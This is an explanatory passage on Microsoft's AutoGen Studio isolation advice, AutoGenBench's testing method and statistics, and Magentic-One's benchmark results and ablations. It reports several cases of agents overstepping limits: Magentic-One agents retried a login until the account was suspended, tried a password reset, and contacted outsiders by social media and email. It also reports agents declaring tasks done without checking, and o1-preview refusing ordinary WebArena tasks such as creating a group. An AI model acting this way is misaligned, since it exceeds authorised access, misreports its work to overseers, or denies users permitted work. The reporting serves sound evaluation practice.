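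The stable version is a reasonable choice for trying out a team on harmless data if the developer keeps it isolated. Microsoft recommends running it in a container or under an account with few permissions, with a firewall that blocks connections from other machines. It also advises against running Studio on the same machine as an agent that browses untrusted pages or runs arbitrary code. This advice is awkward because browsing and running code are among the most obvious things to try in Studio. A developer who needs them can follow The Hacker News's suggestion and put Studio and the agent in separate containers or virtual machines. Putting both in one container would limit the damage to that container, but the agent could still reach Studio.

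## How does AutoGenBench measure agents, and what can its results show?

In Studio, a developer watches one run at a time. AutoGenBench, Microsoft's command-line testing tool, runs a fixed set of tasks, repeats each one as many times as the developer specifies, and counts the successes. The tasks usually come from public benchmarks, which are collections of problems with known answers or automatic checks.

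### Three design principles

In the launch post, Microsoft names three principles behind the tool: repetition, isolation and instrumentation. Each guards against a different mistake.

Running a task several times keeps a developer from mistaking a lucky success for ability. A team of agents that solves a task once might fail on the next two attempts, because the model's output varies and the code it writes may call a search engine whose results change.

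AutoGenBench starts every run in a fresh container so that the order of runs doesn't affect the results. Suppose two agents took the same test on one computer without this isolation, and both needed a Python library that wasn't installed. The first agent's code would crash, and the agent would have to find the cause and install the library. The second agent would look more efficient only because the library was already there. If an agent deleted a file that later agents needed, it could make them look less efficient.

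Instrumentation means logging everything and calculating the scores from the logs. Without logs, a developer could not tell a wrong answer from a run that failed because an API key had expired. Researchers can also use the logs to calculate other measures later, such as the number of messages per task, without paying for the runs again.

### From task file to results

HumanEval, one of the benchmarks AutoGenBench supports, has 164 short programming problems, each solved by writing a Python function that passes a set of tests. In the current version of AutoGenBench, a setup script downloads the problems and writes a task file for each template. A template contains the code for one team of agents.

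The developer then starts the runs with the command `agbench run`. Adding `--repeat 3` runs each problem three times, and `--subsample 0.1` selects a tenth of the problems. Repetition is a design principle, but the default is one run per problem, so the developer can't see how much results vary between runs. Two teams tested on separate random samples may also get problems of different difficulty.

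A second command, `agbench tabulate`, prints the successes and failures. Each run also has its own folder, which according to the tool's README contains the date, the AutoGen version, all console output, each agent's messages, and any code or files the agents produced.

Microsoft warned in the launch post that `tabulate` was an early preview, and that users should check its figures against the logs before citing them in academic work. This is good advice for any automatic scoring, because some benchmarks compare an answer with the expected text and can count a correct answer in the wrong format as a failure.

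### Sixteen problems, three runs each

The launch post gives example results for a two-agent team using GPT-4, which attempted 16 HumanEval problems three times each. The team solved 14 in the first round, 16 in the second and 15 in the third. It failed one problem twice and another once.

These results give three different success rates:

- **93.75%** of the runs succeeded (45 of 48). This estimates how often a single attempt works.
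- **100%** of the problems had at least one success (16 of 16). This matters if the developer can try several times and has a way to pick out the correct attempt.
- **87.5%** of the problems succeeded every time (14 of 16). This matters if the team has to work unattended and each failure is costly.

The last two figures depend on the number of runs, and neither means much unless that number is reported. More runs can only raise the share of problems solved at least once, and can only lower the share solved every time.

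Runs of the same problem tend to have the same result, so the 48 runs are not 48 independent tests. The team solved 14 of the 16 problems all three times, and solving the same problem two more times adds little evidence about the 148 problems it never tried. Treating the runs as independent would give a standard error, the typical size of a chance error, of about 3.5 percentage points, which is too small.

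A better method is to average the three runs for each problem and calculate the error from the 16 averages. This gives an error of about 4.5 points, roughly the same as for 29 independent runs. Even this estimate is rough, because the sample is small and nearly every run succeeded. Repeating these 16 problems a thousand times would give a very precise score for them but leave the score on the rest of HumanEval almost as uncertain as before. To estimate that score with 48 runs, a developer would do better to run 48 different problems once each. Repeats are better for finding out which problems the team solves only some of the time.

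### What a score applies to

Microsoft says AutoGenBench evaluates "specific end-to-end configurations of agents", not a model or a framework in general. The 93.75% score came from GPT-4 with that two-agent template, its prompts and its way of running code. A different prompt might change the score as much as a different model would.

This makes published scores hard to compare. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 7*, notes that the papers on ChatDev and MetaGPT, two multi-agent systems for writing software, can report contradictory results on each other's systems without either being obviously wrong. A fair test of an added reviewer agent changes only the team, just as a fair comparison of v0.2 with v0.4 changes only the version.

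Containers help with this, but they control only what is inside them. A website can change its layout between two runs, a search engine can reorder its results, and a provider can update a hosted model without changing its name. Asking for a dated version of the model prevents the last problem as long as the provider offers that version. Nothing similar exists for the live web, so it is safer to test two teams in the same week than to compare a new result with one from last year.

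A new container also can't undo what an agent did outside the old one. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that could not log in to a test website because of a configuration mistake. They kept trying until the site suspended the account, and then tried to reset its password. An agent in a new container would still have found the account suspended.

### Does it work with v0.4?

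Microsoft's documents leave it unclear whether AutoGenBench supports v0.4. Microsoft listed it among the upgraded developer tools in the v0.4 launch post. In the README, however, Microsoft states that the tool works with all 0.1 and 0.2 versions and doesn't mention 0.4.

The README is out of date on this point. Fourney and colleagues had already used the tool with v0.4 in 2024, and the README's example runs their team of agents, Magentic-One. On 31 January 2025, a change to AutoGen's code removed an older Magentic-One package, directed users to the new version in AgentChat, and updated the folders for the HumanEval, GAIA, AssistantBench and WebArena benchmarks.

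Only the GAIA and HumanEval folders remain in Microsoft's main code, although the README still links to an AssistantBench folder. The README also marks its installation section as "Deprecated currently". Anyone repeating the whole Magentic-One evaluation would have to recover the missing folders from the project's history.

### How Magentic-One scored

Magentic-One is the five-agent team whose failed runs appeared in the AGDebugger study. Its lead agent, the Orchestrator, writes down known facts, guesses and a plan. It then assigns steps to four other agents, which browse the web, read files, write code and run it. After each step, the Orchestrator checks whether the task is done and whether the team is repeating itself. If the team stalls too often, the Orchestrator revises the plan and starts again.

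Fourney and colleagues tested Magentic-One on three benchmarks between August and October 2024. GAIA contains questions that take several steps and tools to answer, such as which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. AssistantBench contains errands on real websites, such as finding a supermarket near Lincoln Park in Chicago that sells a ready-to-eat salad for under $15. WebArena uses working imitations of websites, including a shop and a forum, and can check whether the agent left the site in the right state.

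The table shows scores in percent with 95% confidence intervals. The AssistantBench scores include partial credit.

| | GAIA | AssistantBench | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 300 | 181 | 812 |
| Magentic-One with GPT-4o | 32.3 ± 5.3 | 25.3 ± 6.3 | 32.8 ± 3.2 |
| Magentic-One with GPT-4o and o1-preview | 38.0 ± 5.5 | 27.7 ± 6.5 | No score |
| GPT-4 baseline | 6.7 ± 2.8 | 16.5 ± 5.4 | 14.9 ± 2.4 |
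| Best other system listed | 40.5 ± 5.6 | 26.4 ± 6.4 | 57.1 ± 3.4 |
| Humans | 92.0 ± 3.1 | Not given | 78.2 ± 2.8 |

The version with o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model, has no WebArena score because the model refused 26% of the tasks on one site and 12% on another. One refused task was simply to create a group and add members.

Fourney and colleagues call Magentic-One's results "statistically competitive" with the best systems of the time. On GAIA and AssistantBench, this means a significance test found no clear difference between Magentic-One and the leaders, though the test could not have detected a small one. With 300 questions, Magentic-One's 38.0% on GAIA is also not significantly different from another system's 33.3% or the 32.3% of its own GPT-4o version. On WebArena, two systems scored significantly higher, one of them by 24 points. These results only loosely support Microsoft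 Research's January 2025 claim that AutoGen agents had shown "state-of-the-art performance on multiple agentic benchmarks".

The confidence intervals allow for chance in both the choice of tasks and the run, but because they use one result per task, they can't show whether the team would solve the same tasks again. WebArena's 812 tasks come from a smaller number of templates, so many of them are similar. The calculation treats them as independent, which probably makes the WebArena interval too narrow. Counting 48 runs of 16 problems as 48 separate tests is the same mistake.

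WebArena also has no hidden test set. Fourney and colleagues therefore divided its tasks in two, used one part while setting up the system, and ran the other part only once. Magentic-One scored 35.1% on the first part and 30.5% on the second. They took the gap as a sign of mild over-fitting, meaning that the system had become better suited to the tasks used during setup. They may be right, but a gap of this size could also be due to chance, according to the test they used elsewhere. Few developers divide the tasks this way, though it takes only some discipline.

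### Removing parts of the team

The researchers tested what each part of the team contributed by removing or replacing one agent at a time and running the GPT-4o version on GAIA's 165 practice questions. Replacing the Orchestrator with a simple group chat manager, which only picked the next speaker, reduced performance by 31%. Removing any one of the other agents reduced it by 21% to 39%, with the largest drop for the agent that reads files.

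The experiment shows that the parts were useful to this team, but not that five agents are better than one, because removing an agent also removed its tools. A comparison with a single agent that has all the same tools would settle this, but the paper leaves that to future research. Replacing the Orchestrator also removed planning, progress checks and detailed instructions at once, so the 31% can't be attributed to any one of them.

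The logs, unlike the scores, show how the remaining agents tried to make up for missing ones. When the agents that write and run code were missing, the file-reading agent sometimes read a program and worked out what it would print. The other agents looked for a PDF viewer on the web when the file reader was missing.

Reading logs by hand is slow, so Fourney and colleagues had GPT-4o write a post-mortem for each task, label the problems and group similar labels. The most common problem was repeating an action that had already failed, and the second most common was declaring a task finished without checking the result. Both are plausible, but the labels need the same checking as `tabulate`. Some of GPT-4o's examples, such as a data migration and revisions to a manuscript, don't look like tasks from any of the three benchmarks and may be invented.

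The evaluation measured only correctness. Microsoft said in the launch post that it planned to add cost, completion time and conversation turns to AutoGenBench's metrics, but the Magentic-One paper gives only a rough estimate of several dollars and tens of minutes per task. At three dollars per task, one pass through WebArena would cost over $2,400, which helps explain why researchers don't repeat every task ten times.

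The scores are out of date because they cover models from 2024 and leaderboards from October of that year, and developers have replaced those models several times since.

### Do newer models still need repeated tests?

Repeated runs are still necessary with better models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a group.

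The gap resembles the one in the HumanEval example between 93.75% of runs and 87.5% of problems, though Kelly and colleagues' condition is stricter because it includes variants. Across all 18 models, the rate of succeeding at least once exceeded the rate of succeeding consistently by 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. A developer who checked only whether a model could ever solve a task would miss most of the difference between good and poor models.

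Kelly and colleagues built each group from a prompt that at least one of five models had already got wrong in four tries, so the benchmark concentrates on weak spots and these figures don't predict how often a model fails in ordinary use. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. They also left out tools and agent software to measure the models alone. An agent may do better because it can check its work, or worse because it needs many correct steps in a row. If each step succeeded 97% of the time and errors were independent, ten steps would all succeed only about 74% of the time.

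Repeating a test sometimes changes the total very little. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) tested several models five times on exam questions about Scrum, a method for organising software projects. No model's total varied by more than 1.6 percentage points under the same prompt. The HumanEval totals varied more partly because one changed result among 16 problems moves the total by over six points. A steady total can also hide answers that change in opposite directions, and it doesn't show that the answers are correct, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

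### Scoring the code instead

Running agents is slow, expensive and sometimes risky. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, a 2024 workshop paper by Stein, Cihon and colleagues, proposes reading an application's code instead. This method is meant to measure how far an agent can act without human control, not how well it does its job.

In the longer version, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) scored ten AutoGen applications on five attributes: the actions agents can take, the environment they run in, how their interactions are arranged, how often they consult a person, and how well someone can observe them. Each attribute had three levels, and most depended on settings in the code. For example, an application scored high on autonomy if it ran code outside Docker or never asked for human input. Eight of the ten received the highest score for actions, usually because their agents could run any code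 they wrote. AutoGen Studio was one of the eight, and it also received the highest scores for its environment and lack of human involvement.

Three researchers scored every application. Their overall agreement was 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For actions it was 0.30, partly because developers can add their own tools that the standard settings don't show. The method is therefore better for finding applications that run code outside a container than for ranking applications by what their agents can do.

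Code inspection also misses behaviour that appears only when agents run. In a few of Magentic-One's runs, the agents tried to get help from people by posting on social media or emailing textbook authors, and one drafted a freedom of information request. A reviewer could have learned from the code that the agents had a web browser, but not that they would use it this way. But a reviewer can find a missing container before any agent can delete a file, so it makes sense to inspect the code first and then run the agents with the restrictions the inspection suggests. Anyone who does this for a v0.4 application will need a new list of settings, because Cihon and colleagues based theirs on v0.2.
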